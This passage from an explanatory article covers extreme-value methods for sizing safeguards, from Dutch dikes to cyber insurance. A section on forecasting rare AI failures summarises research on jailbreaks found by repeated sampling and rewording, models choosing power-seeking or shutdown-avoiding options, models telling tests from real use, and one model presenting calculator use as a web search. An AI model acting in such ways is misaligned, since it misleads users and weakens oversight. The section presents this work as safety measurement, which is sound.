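| With services centred on 0.4, spread 0.1 | 0.41 | 1,030 |

The local data cannot settle which group is right, since 0.5 is within one standard error of both 0.1 and 0.4.

Part of the fall to 470 comes from holding the scale fixed. With a scale of 50, surges exceed the threshold by 100 on average if ξ = 0.5, but by only 57 if ξ = 0.12. If the recorded surges exceeded it by 100 on average, the scale has to rise to 88 to match them, and the 100-year level becomes about 750. A planner who borrows ξ should therefore refit the scale.

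The spread must describe how much the true ξ differs between services. A common mistake is to use the standard error of the group's average, which shrinks as more services are added, even if they differ widely. With 25 services whose true values have a standard deviation of 0.3, that standard error is 0.06, and using it would give the group 98% of the weight instead of about two-thirds. Neighbouring sites also share surges, so ten gauges on one coast over fifty years provide far less than 500 years of independent evidence.

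Hail researchers have to pool data from many places because hail rarely hits any one spot. In south-western France, a network with an average of 772 hailpads (boards that record the dents) registered 4,857 hailfalls in 23 years, or about six per pad. Earlier studies merged data from whole districts, which hides differences within them. Ehrensperger, Meyer and colleagues (2025), in *From Radar to Risk*, instead let the hail distribution vary with atmospheric conditions, so that data from places with similar weather can inform estimates for a place with little data.

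### Ordinary events below the threshold

Ehrensperger and colleagues also used every hail day, not just the worst of each year. This metastatistical approach fits a distribution to ordinary events and then calculates how large the biggest of a year's events is likely to be. They chose the Weibull distribution, under which the largest stone in a year with n hail days stays below size x with probability

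[1 − exp(−(x/C)^w)]^n.

C sets the typical size and w sets how quickly large stones become rare. The analyst calculates this for each year on record and averages the results.

Suppose C is 1 cm and w is 1. The chance of a destructive stone, one above 5 cm, is 6.5% in a quiet year with 10 hail days and 18% in a busy year with 30, or about 12% on average. If w is 0.8 instead, the average chance rises to 40%, but the median stone shrinks only from 0.69 to 0.63 cm, so ordinary hail days look much the same in both cases.

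*Determining return levels of extreme daily precipitation, reservoir inflow, and dry spells* also tested the metastatistical method, and recommends it over a generalized Pareto fit only if the underlying distribution matches the data well. For example, the Weibull distribution was a poor choice for Austria's five-minute rainfall extremes.

Ehrensperger and colleagues had 14 years of radar data, calibrated with about 3,900 reports of hailstone size, and extrapolated only to the 30-year level. Cyber insurers want to extrapolate much further, because they worry about single incidents that hit many companies at once, and one list has only 24 such catastrophes in thirty years. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) used a language model to find more than 150 smaller events with several victims in insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. They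 ranked the events by number of victims, adjusted for the number of claims each year, and fitted a power law. Under the fit, events ten times as large are about 5.5 times as rare, which corresponds to ξ of about 1.35, close to the estimates for epidemics.

They then extended the curve beyond the largest event in the data, the 2023 breach of the file-transfer program MOVEit.

| Size relative to MOVEit | Mean return period | Standard deviation |
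|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 years | 3 years |
| 10 | 28 years | 40 years |
| 100 | 206 years | 621 years |

They put the loss from the hundredfold event at about $200 billion and consider it insurable. Their mean return period of 206 years is very rough, because the standard deviation is three times as large. Averaging possible return periods also makes an event look rarer than it is. If 20 years and 400 years are equally likely, the mean is 210 years, but the average annual chance is 1 in 38. However, two curves with thinner tails, which would make the hundredfold event rarer, fitted slightly but not significantly better than the power law.

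Over 28 years, the list of catastrophes contains nine events at least as large as the tenfold estimate, where the fit predicts one. If the true rate were one in 28 years, the chance of nine or more would be about one in a million. Henderson and colleagues reply that most of the losses came between 1998 and 2004, and that the number of victims is only loosely related to cost. If they are right that the early years were too different to be a guide to the present, claims from 2020 to 2024 may be an equally poor guide to the 2030s.

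### Simulated surges

A simulator can produce surges that nobody has seen, as it did for Hook of Holland, but running a detailed model for long enough takes a lot of computing time. In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) say the run must be ten or more times as long as the return period. They found a way to concentrate the computing time on the runs most likely to produce extremes.

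The study started 400 simulated summers on 2 July in PlaSim, a relatively simple climate model. At set times, an AI weather model trained on 100 years of PlaSim output forecast which runs were heading for a heat wave around 1 August. The algorithm copied those runs and stopped the others. To keep the estimated probabilities unbiased, each copy counts for less, so if a run is split into four, each copy counts as a quarter of a run. The study compared its results for seven-day heat waves over France and the US Midwest with 50,000 ordinary PlaSim runs, which it treated as the truth.

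| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| 400 ordinary runs | accurate up to return periods of about 50 years |
| 400 runs, copied according to current temperature | levels off beyond about 100 years |
| 50,000 runs of the AI weather model alone | wrong even for ten-year events |
| Generalized Pareto fits to 400 ordinary runs | range includes the truth, but is up to four times as wide as with AI guidance |
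| 400 runs, copied according to the AI forecast | accurate up to 50,000 years |

The fitted tails did worse even though each fit had 400 summers of data, far more than most planners have. The second method could mislead a planner more seriously, because it levelled off as if heat waves had a physical limit, when there was none.

The "truth" in this test was PlaSim's own simulation of an unchanging climate. Lancelin and colleagues do not address whether its rarest heat waves resemble real ones. If a model's storms are 10% too weak, 50,000 runs will produce a very precise estimate that is 10% too low. The problem is worse for attacks or customer demand, where no physical laws constrain the simulator and its surges reflect the designer's assumptions about how people behave.

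### Older traces

Flood marks, chronicles and layers of sand can extend a record by centuries. Before the Fukushima disaster of 2011, for example, geologists had found sand that a tsunami left far inland in 869. Such traces rarely give an exact size, but they can show that a surge passed some level. If the tail model implies r surges a year above that level, the probability of finding exactly k of them in h years is

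e^(−rh) (rh)^k / k!.

The planner multiplies the likelihood of the measured surges by this figure.

Suppose old archives show whether the load in the running example ever passed 1,000 in the thirty years before measurements began. A surge that large comes about once in 1,000 years if ξ = 0.2 and once in 50 years if ξ = 0.5. Finding none in the archives would favour 0.2 by less than 2 to 1, while finding one would favour 0.5 by about 12 to 1.

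A single false trace can therefore badly distort the estimate, for instance if geologists mistake storm sand for tsunami sand. A lack of written records is even weaker evidence that no event occurred than the calculation suggests if nobody at the time would have written the event down. Starting the observation period at the oldest known extreme event also overstates the rate, because it leaves out the quiet centuries before it. A coast or a service may also have changed so much that an old surge would be a different size today.

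### Physical limits

If loads cannot physically exceed some limit, the tail can be cut off there. In the running example with ξ = 0.5, a limit of 1,000 lowers the 100-year level from 1,414 to about 820, and a limit of 2,000 lowers it to about 1,160. With ξ = 0.2, a limit of 1,000 lowers the level only from 571 to about 560. A limit therefore helps most when the tail is heavy, but an error in the limit also does the most harm then.

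It is easy to set a limit too low, as the Dutch committee did around 1920 by relying on the largest recorded surge. A better limit comes from the mechanism that produces the event. For example, a botnet cannot send more traffic than its devices can upload. At 60 megabits per second each, the one to four million devices that Cloudflare attributes to Aisuru could send 60 to 240 Tbps, or two to eight times the largest attack on record. But that limit applies only to Aisuru, and attackers can infect more devices or find faster ones.

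### Near misses

A near miss is an event that would have become a disaster if one more safeguard had failed. Near misses are more common than disasters, so they provide more data for estimating how often disasters happen. Suppose a company has 20 near misses in ten years, and the last safeguard fails 5% of the time. The company should expect a disaster about once a decade, though it has a 36% chance of seeing none in those ten years. If the safeguard fails 1% of the time, the company should expect a disaster about once every fifty years.

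Usually nobody has measured how often the last safeguard fails. It may also fail more often in a large surge than it has in small ones, because a response team that handles one intrusion well may miss the tenth on the same day.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, finds that few people document AI near misses well. Records of near misses in cyberattacks are also poor, because criminals mostly publicise their successes and companies often hide attacks to protect their reputation.

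### Expert judgement

When there is too little data, planners ask experts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) presents nine models of cyberattacks, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. The modellers first estimated these factors for attackers without useful AI, then asked how each would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve hacking tasks of a given difficulty.

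Even the starting figures required a lot of judgement. For ransomware attacks on smaller companies, the modellers found no direct count of attempts per criminal group. They estimated 150 a year from staff time, 350 from past successes, and 400 from a guess at how often a group needs a payout to stay motivated. They settled on 200, with a range of 75 to 500. They also estimated that there were about 10 such groups, with a range of 1 to 40. Multiplying the two central estimates gives 2,000 attempts a year, but multiplying the low ends gives 75 and the high ends 20,000.

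Nine cybersecurity experts separately estimated the effect of AI on this scenario, discussed their estimates and then revised them. Each gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. This procedure is meant to reduce overconfidence. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attacks, than about probabilities. The modellers concede that people find extreme outcomes hard to judge intuitively. They did not separately model the tail of damage per attack, which is the part that matters most for sizing a safeguard.

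Reviewers can catch some errors. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Murray, Barrett and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to an expert for review, and the expert objected to all three. The test involved only one expert in one field, and the falsified figures may have been easier to spot than honest mistakes.

Because experts are scarce, language models simulating experts supplied the AI estimates for the other eight scenarios. In the ransomware scenario, which both groups estimated, the language models' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. But the models' quantities were up to 70% lower, and the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large as the models'.

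In two scenarios, AI appeared to reduce the expected damage. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to language models' tendency to replace wide, lopsided ranges with narrow, symmetric ones. Suppose the median damage from an attack is $1 million, and one attack in twenty costs more than $20 million. Under a log-normal distribution, the average is about $5.2 million. If an estimator lowers the $20 million to $5 million and keeps the same median, the average falls to $1.6 million. Underestimating extreme losses can therefore make AI appear to reduce damage. Jackson and colleagues add that using language models to estimate the risks of language models is circular, particularly when there are few outcomes to check the estimates against.

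### Hazards with no losses on record

Insurers sometimes have to price events that have never happened. In 2024 a US government programme asked them to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. The scenario specified the street corner, the wind and the amount of caesium, so an insurer could work out which of its policies covered people and buildings downwind without needing to know how likely such an attack was.

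*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing the same for AI. One group would write detailed catastrophe scenarios, and a separate group of underwriters would estimate their probabilities and losses. This is meant to counter what the paper calls the Lucretius problem, the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience. Working through a scenario's steps can also lower an estimate by showing that a frightening story is implausible. The method still leaves out any catastrophe that nobody imagines.

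Modellers use cyber incidents to estimate the size of the losses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that insurers can extrapolate much of the cost of an AI incident from non-AI incidents of the same kind, such as data breaches. This is reasonable for a single incident, since leaked records cost about the same whether or not an AI system leaked them. But past breaches are of little help in estimating how often AI systems will leak records.

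In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) use two sets of cases to estimate losses from AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. They used 10,037 public cyber incidents to check that their list of loss types was complete. To set the scale of losses, they used 31 cases with published amounts, from $812 for an airline chatbot's wrong advice to $2.3 billion for a cyberattack on a US healthcare payment company. They did not use either set to estimate how often losses occur. An expert reviewer accepted 295 of their 300 risk labels unchanged, but they acknowledge that nobody has checked the dollar amounts against settled insurance claims.

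The chance that many customers suffer losses at once is even harder to estimate. Normally an insurer's average claim becomes more predictable as it gains customers. Suppose, however, that a faulty update to a widely used AI model has a chance q of hitting all of them in the same year. The average claim is μ₀ in a normal year and μ₁ in a bad one. Xu and colleagues show that, however many customers there are, the variance of the average claim does not fall below

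q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)².

If q is 1%, μ₀ is $1,000 and μ₁ is $100,000, the average claim has a mean of about $2,000 and a standard deviation of about $9,900. The size of the reserves the insurer must hold for a bad year depends on μ₁, while q determines whether such a year is common enough to plan for. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) concludes that there are too few AI catastrophes to estimate this kind of dependence directly, and that the only option is to use analogues such as cloud outages and attacks on software suppliers. The choice of reference class is therefore decisive, as it was for the twelve surges.

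Jackson and colleagues report that many scenario models may give only a lower bound on total risk, because they cover a fraction of what could go wrong. The workshop participants expected the field to need several models. If models with different assumptions rank the same safeguards as most effective, the ranking is useful even when their loss estimates differ widely. It is much less useful to a planner who has already chosen a safeguard and needs to know how large to build it.

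## Forecasting rare AI model failures from small tests

AI developers have an advantage over insurers and dike engineers, because they can run a model as often as they can afford before any customer uses it. But even a large test is tiny compared with later use. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day. At that scale, a failure that occurs once in a million messages occurs about 2,500 times a day. If a test of 1,000 queries finds no failure, the rule of three still allows a failure rate as high as 0.3%, or 7.5 million failures a day. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that behaviour unseen during development is therefore likely to become prominent in use.

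### A probability for every query

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same query can get thousands of refusals and then a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful queries to five models trained to refuse them. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the queries. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers per query, at least one was harmful for 74% of the queries. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6% but reached only 64%. The two models would have looked equally safe in a test with one answer per query.

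*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) replaces the yes-or-no outcome with the probability p that a query produces the unwanted behaviour. A model might refuse two queries in a test even though one had a 1 in 10 chance of producing the behaviour and the other 1 in a million. Recording the probabilities preserves that difference, as daily tide gauge readings include high water that a list of floods would omit.

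These probabilities can answer several questions. One is how likely the most dangerous query is to succeed, which Jones and colleagues call the worst-query risk. Another is what share of queries exceed some threshold, such as a 50% chance. A third is how likely the model is to fail at least once if each of n queries gets one answer:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

The probability of at least one failure can be high even if each query is very unlikely to cause one. With 10,000 independent queries that each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure, it is about 63%.

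### Extending the line

The forecast has four steps.

1. Estimate p for each of the m test queries and convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). The score rises with p and can take any value, so extrapolating it never gives a probability above 100%.
2. Take the ten highest scores and estimate how rare each is. The highest has an estimated frequency of 1/(m + 1), the second highest 2/(m + 1), and so on.
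3. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries that score above ψ. The slope a is negative.
4. For n queries in use, set S to 1/n and solve for the score, ψₙ = −(ln n + b)/a. The forecast of the worst-query risk is then exp(−exp(−ψₙ)).

Suppose one test query in 100 has a probability p of at least 0.01% of producing the failure, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 0.1%. From the first threshold to the second, −ln p falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If the trend is a straight line on a log-log plot, −ln p falls by another quarter of its value each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

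| Queries | Forecast worst-query risk |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 2% |
| 1 million | 5% |
| 1 billion | 29% |

If the line also describes ordinary queries, the model would fail about eight times in a million queries, although its worst query would succeed only one time in twenty. Someone deciding how many people should handle such failures needs the first number.

The forecast is sensitive to small changes in the test. If one query in 100 had reached 0.03% instead of 0.01%, the forecast for a billion queries would be 7% instead of 29%.

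A straight line means the scores have an exponential tail, the case ξ = 0. Jones and colleagues call this the Gumbel-tail method, after the extreme value distribution with that shape. It avoids estimating ξ, which is hard to do from short records, but the forecast is wrong if the scores have a different tail. They support the choice with an analogy. As developers train a language model for longer, the logarithm of its error falls roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the computation used. Searching through more queries for the worst one is also a kind of optimisation, so it may follow a similar line, though the analogy does not prove this.

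### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, tested the method on 19 kinds of dangerous information. For each kind, they had a Claude model write 100,000 queries. They made a forecast from a small sample of these and compared it with a larger sample that stood in for real use. They also tested a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the test scores, while their method fits a line to the highest ten. The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

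| Forecast | Settings | Straight line | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, dangerous information | Four models, 100 to 1,000 test queries, 10,000 to 90,000 in use | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold, dangerous information | Thresholds of 10% to 90%, 100 to 1,000 test queries | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| At least one failure, dangerous information | 1,000 test queries, 10,000 to 500,000 in use | 1.3 | 2.5 |
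| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned action | Only tests in which no system prompt had done so | 1.05 | 4.1 |

The straight-line forecasts of worst-query risk had an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, but 72% of them were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal baseline, an important difference because underestimates give false reassurance. For 10,000 queries in use, increasing the test from 100 to 1,000 queries reduced the average error from 2.2 to 1.3 orders of magnitude.

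The most quoted result is that 86% of forecasts of misuse over 90,000 queries, made from tests of 900 queries, were within a factor of ten. This result covers only one test size and one deployment size. The 100,000 queries per topic allow only one such comparison for each topic and model, or at most 76 in total.

In most of these tests, p was the probability of one specific sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but ignores every other way of giving the same information. Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller, more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which they sampled 100 to 500 answers per query and counted those that contained a key term. The average error was only 0.17, and the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst query would have more than a 50% chance of producing such an answer.

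The last row of the table concerns actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Jones and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 system prompts, which are standing instructions that set up a model for a particular job. They then measured how often the same model, given these prompts, chose the misaligned option in multiple-choice questions. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* reports an average error of 0.05 in forecasting worst-query risk, against 0.12 for the baseline (differences in probability, not powers of ten). For questions on which no test prompt had raised the probability of the misaligned option above 50%, the errors were 0.14 and 0.18. The advantage was much smaller on these questions, which are the ones for which a developer needs a forecast. Multiple-choice answers may also differ from what a model does when it can act freely.

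No experiment extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion in use requires a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues think the method would extend to such scales, but in one set of experiments it overestimated slightly, and the error grew with the extrapolation factor.

### Measuring very small probabilities

The method depends on good estimates of p for the riskiest queries, and these require a lot of sampling. Liu and colleagues say that estimating a probability of 1 in 100,000 takes around a million answers to a single query.

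Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to reduce the number of answers needed. They add a vector to the model's internal activations that makes harmful answers more common, sample from this altered model, and correct for the change by weighting each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose 20% of the altered model's answers are harmful, and each of those is 2,000 times less likely under the original. The original model's p is then 0.2/2,000, or 1 in 10,000. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000.

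The comparison used 10,000 ordinary answers per query, so it could not check estimates far below one in 10,000, and some are below one in a billion. The method can also miss harmful answers that the altered model rarely gives, and it relies on another AI model to judge which answers are harmful. If that judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, those errors will hide a true rate of one in a million.

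Liu and colleagues use the original model instead of building an altered one. They generate many answers in parallel, pause at intervals, and use the model's internal activations to group the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to become harmful. They then copy answers in the sparse, dangerous groups and drop some from the crowded ones, much as Lancelin and colleagues did with simulated heat waves. Poor grouping makes the estimate noisier, but it remains correct on average. If the developer later changes the definition of harm, it can reuse the same answers, whereas an altered model built for the old definition may fail.

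The best estimator also depends on whether an overestimate or an underestimate is worse. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) estimated probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion in very small models. Searching for inputs that caused the rare output often found none, which gave an estimate of zero. Of two methods that avoided this, one was usually more accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. The other tended to overestimate, and did better when underestimates counted far more.

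### Training a model to fail predictably

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examined why the straight-line forecast fails. Part of the error is noise, which usually makes the forecast too high because the highest test score tends to be rarer than estimated. This fits Jones and colleagues' finding that the method overestimated more often than it underestimated. The other errors depend on the model. The tail may curve away from the line, or the real queries may include a rare, dangerous kind that the test lacks.

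On real data these errors can outweigh the noise. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, so developers cannot rely on the method's tendency to overestimate as a safety margin.

Their remedy is to change the model instead of the forecasting method. In what they call forecastability training, they repeatedly split a set of queries into a small "test" and a large "deployment", forecast the deployment results from the test results, and train the model to reduce the forecast error.

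In the main language-model experiment, the model played a game in which it knew a password and had to keep it secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were attacks optimised by a computer search, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. On passwords the model had not trained on, forecastability training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, which means the typical error fell by a factor of nearly 8. Ordinary safety training and correcting the forecast afterwards each cut the squared error by less than a factor of 6.

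That gain may have little practical value, because both forecastability training and ordinary safety training also lowered the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude, leaving a risk too small to need an accurate forecast. A second version of forecastability training, which tries to change the model as little as possible, is a better guide to the method's usefulness. It cut the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in a harder password game and 3.2 on the toxic prompts, where the forecast improved for 33 of 40 sets of new prompts.

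Training of this kind can also make a model more predictable by making it more dangerous. When Schwarzer and Niekum left out a rule that stops the model from raising its own risk scores, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest leak probability rose from about 11% to over 50%. The language models they trained had at most 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), which is small by current standards.

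### When real queries differ from the test

Jones and colleagues drew test queries and "deployment" queries from the same source, so they tested only a change in the number of queries. Real users may ask different things.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave. They took conversations that users had held with the previous model, had GPT-5.4 write the next reply, and counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They then compared the results with real use after release. Across several releases, the median error was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for using the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000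 replies, and the real rate was 35.2.

Williams and colleagues then replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations to separate the causes of the forecasting errors. Most of the large errors came from differences between the test system and the live one. Changes in what users wrote would have caused an error of at most about 2.5. That is reassuring for common failures, but the method cannot measure failures rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. Schwarzer and Niekum proved that, in a large enough deployment, two sets of queries that are almost identical by standard measures can differ by any amount in their highest scores.

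Forecast errors can be larger when the test conversations come from a different group of users. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 with recent OpenAI models. For 95% of the forecasts, the error was less than a factor of about 11. But for failures linked to agentic work, in which the model uses tools to carry out a task, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. Few people used chatbots that way when WildChat was collected.

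In the worked example, suppose a new group sends one query in 10,000, and each of its queries has a 20% chance of causing a failure. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none of the group's queries. But a million queries would contain about 100 of them, causing about 20 failures on top of the eight that the line implies.

The forecast also fails against attackers who adapt, because their queries are not independent. Someone who finds a query with a 1% chance of success can send it 300 times and have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. They can also reword it. When Angell and colleagues had an AI model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each harmful query, the chance of a harmful answer often changed by several powers of ten. In one case it rose from less than one in a million to 19%. An attacker needs only the best rewording, and if that rewording spreads online, a kind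 of query that was too rare to appear in the test becomes common.

Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to forecast the worst case among unseen queries, and the forecasts were close. However, they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every query had rewordings in both the test and deployment sets, and the deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the test set. An experiment by Schwarzer and Niekum gives a better idea of what happens when attackers change method. When the test contained only the mildest type of password attack and deployment contained the other types, the squared forecast error rose from 3.1 to 13.8. Training on the same mismatch largely corrected the forecast, but it required examples of the later attacks.

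The model may also behave differently in a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether transcripts came from tests or real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from conventional tests as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations and about 5% of replayed ones. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the measured probabilities of failure will be too low even when the queries are representative.

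Jones and colleagues suggest repeating the forecast on live queries after release. This shortens the extrapolation and brings new groups of users into the sample, although a group that sends one query in 10,000 will still be missing from most samples of 1,000.

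## Turning an estimate into a size

After estimating the chance of each size of surge, the planner still has to weigh the cost of building too much against the cost of building too little.

### The cost-ratio rule

The rule shopkeepers use to decide how much reserve stock to hold also works for sizing other safeguards. The spare cost, s, is what one unit of capacity costs over a period when nobody needs it. The shortage cost, b, is the loss from lacking one unit that customers would have used, minus the cost of that unit.

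Suppose the planner is considering one more unit, and the load has a chance p of exceeding the present capacity. The extra unit saves b with probability p and wastes s with probability 1 − p. It is worth adding while pb is greater than (1 − p)s, so the planner should stop when

p = s/(s + b).

If a spare unit costs $1,000 a year and a missing one costs $49,000, p is 1 in 50, and the planner should build to the 50-year level. If a missing unit costs $499,000, p is 1 in 500. The table gives the resulting sizes for the service with twelve recorded surges.

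| ξ | Size for 1 in 50 | Size for 1 in 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 330 | 445 |
| 0.2 | 478 | 845 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 3,160 |

An error in the shortage cost does little harm if the tail is thin and a great deal if it is heavy.

The rule also works backwards, from a risk tolerance to the relative harm of missing and idle dollars that it implies. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* advises companies that sell capped subscriptions to hold a reserve large enough that costs exceed income plus reserve in a set share of periods, by convention 1%. A company that follows this advice acts as if each missing dollar did 99 times as much harm as an idle one.

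### Van Dantzig's dike

The cost-ratio rule assumes that the loss grows in proportion to the shortfall. That doesn't hold for a dike, because water that gets over it can ruin everything behind it. Van Dantzig (1956), in *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention*, solved the dike version of the problem for the Delta Committee.

The calculation assumes that a flood causes a total loss L if it passes the dike and no loss otherwise. At Hook of Holland the chance of exceeding a level fell by about the same factor with every extra metre, so if the present chance is p₀ a year, raising the dike by h metres reduces it to p₀e^(−αh). The expected loss is then p₀e^(−αh)L a year. A fund that earns interest at rate δ can pay that amount every year if it holds p₀e^(−αh)L/δ. Raising the dike costs a fixed amount I₀ plus k per metre, so the total cost is

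I₀ + kh + p₀Le^(−αh)/δ.

The best height is the one at which another centimetre of dike costs as much as it saves in expected losses. Setting the derivative to zero gives k = αp₀Le^(−αh)/δ, and therefore

h = (1/α) ln(αp₀L/(δk)).

Take α = 3, p₀ = 0.01, a loss of 20 billion guilders, an interest rate of 2% and a cost of 0.1 billion guilders per metre. The logarithm is then ln 300, so h is 1.9 m. The extra height costs 190 million guilders plus the fixed amount. It reduces the annual chance of a flood from 1 in 100 to 1 in 30,000, and it reduces the fund needed to cover future losses from 10 billion guilders to 33 million.

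Because of the logarithm, the best height is not very sensitive to the costs. Doubling the loss or halving the cost per metre adds only 23 cm. It is more sensitive to how fast the tail thins. With α = 2 instead of 3, the best height is 2.65 m.

Van Dantzig needed this tolerance for error because he doubted most of the inputs. His full calculation also allowed for growing national wealth and for dikes that sink relative to the sea, by perhaps 0.7 m a century. When he gave every constant its least favourable realistic value, the dike at Hook of Holland had to withstand 6.73 m. He considered that combination too pessimistic and thought that about 6.00 m was safe enough, but the committee chose 5.00 m.

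The value of human life was harder to include. Van Dantzig tried doubling the material loss to account for deaths. For the 1953 flood, that puts roughly a million guilders on each life lost (the article prints 100,000, but dividing 1.5 to 2 billion guilders by 1,800 deaths gives about ten times as much). He thought the figure too high to serve as a general norm, yet any sum that seemed acceptable would barely have raised the dikes. He concluded that the authorities, not scientists, had to choose a factor by which to multiply the loss. He also doubted whether a country should base a decision it makes so rarely on an average over many possible futures.

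Eijgenraam (2006), in *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas*, calls van Dantzig's solution "both incomplete and wrong" for a growing economy. That solution returns the flood probability to the same value with each later heightening. But if the property behind the dike grows by 2% a year, a flood after fifty years costs 2.7 times as much. The planner should keep the expected yearly loss within a fixed band, so the flood probability has to fall as wealth grows. In the example above, fifty years of growth requires another 33 cm of dike height. *Optimal Strategies for Flood Prevention* also improves on van Dantzig's model and finds that it is best to raise the dike periodically.

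The formula also does not determine when to build. Eijgenraam recommends waiting until the yearly reduction in expected loss equals a year's interest on the whole investment, including the fixed cost. If the fixed cost in the example is 110 million guilders, the work costs 300 million and the interest is 6 million a year. The expected loss is already 200 million a year, so the work is long overdue. Eijgenraam also found that the risk to central Holland over the next fifty years had followed van Dantzig's pessimistic scenario, which supports his view that the committee's level was too low.

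### The same calculation with a heavy tail

Van Dantzig could tolerate rough estimates of the loss because his tail was exponential. Under a power law, the chance of exceeding a size c is p₀(c/c₀)^(−1/ξ), where c₀ is the present size and p₀ the present chance. Minimising kc + p₀L(c/c₀)^(−1/ξ)/δ gives

c = c₀[p₀L/(ξδkc₀)]^(ξ/(1+ξ)).

Doubling the loss now multiplies the size by 2^(ξ/(1+ξ)) instead of adding a fixed amount.

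| Tail | If the loss doubles | If the loss is 100 times as large |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, α = 3 per metre | add 0.23 m | add 1.5 m |
| Power law, ξ = 0.2 | multiply by 1.12 | multiply by 2.2 |
| Power law, ξ = 0.5 | multiply by 1.26 | multiply by 4.6 |
| Power law, ξ = 1.62 (Cirillo and Taleb's epidemics) | multiply by 1.53 | multiply by 17 |

The two tails also leave different amounts of risk after a safeguard is built to the best size. With the exponential tail, the present value of expected future losses is k/α, however high the dike is. Under the power law, it is ξ times the cost of the safeguard. For ξ = 0.5, a planner who has spent $100 million on the best size should still expect future losses worth $50 million today. It then makes more sense to spend on limiting the damage when the safeguard fails, for example on evacuation plans or backups.

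### Allowing for uncertainty about the tail

The formulas so far treat the tail as known. With a short record, the planner has a range of possible values for ξ and has to combine them. *Uncertainties in return values from extreme value analysis of peaks over threshold* (Jonathan, Randell and colleagues) compares four ways ocean engineers do this. All four give the same design level when the tail is known but can differ widely when it is not.

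Suppose the planner of the service with twelve surges thinks ξ is equally likely to be 0 or 0.5. The 100-year level is 365 in the first case and 1,414 in the second. The four methods combine these two levels as follows.

| Method | 100-year level |
|---|---|
| Find the level that has an average 37% chance of surviving 100 years | 420 |
| Average the two values of ξ and use 0.25 | 650 |
| Average the two levels | 890 |
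| Find the level that has an average 1% chance of being passed in a year | 1,000 |

(The 37% in the first row is the chance that a 100-year level survives 100 years when the tail is known.)

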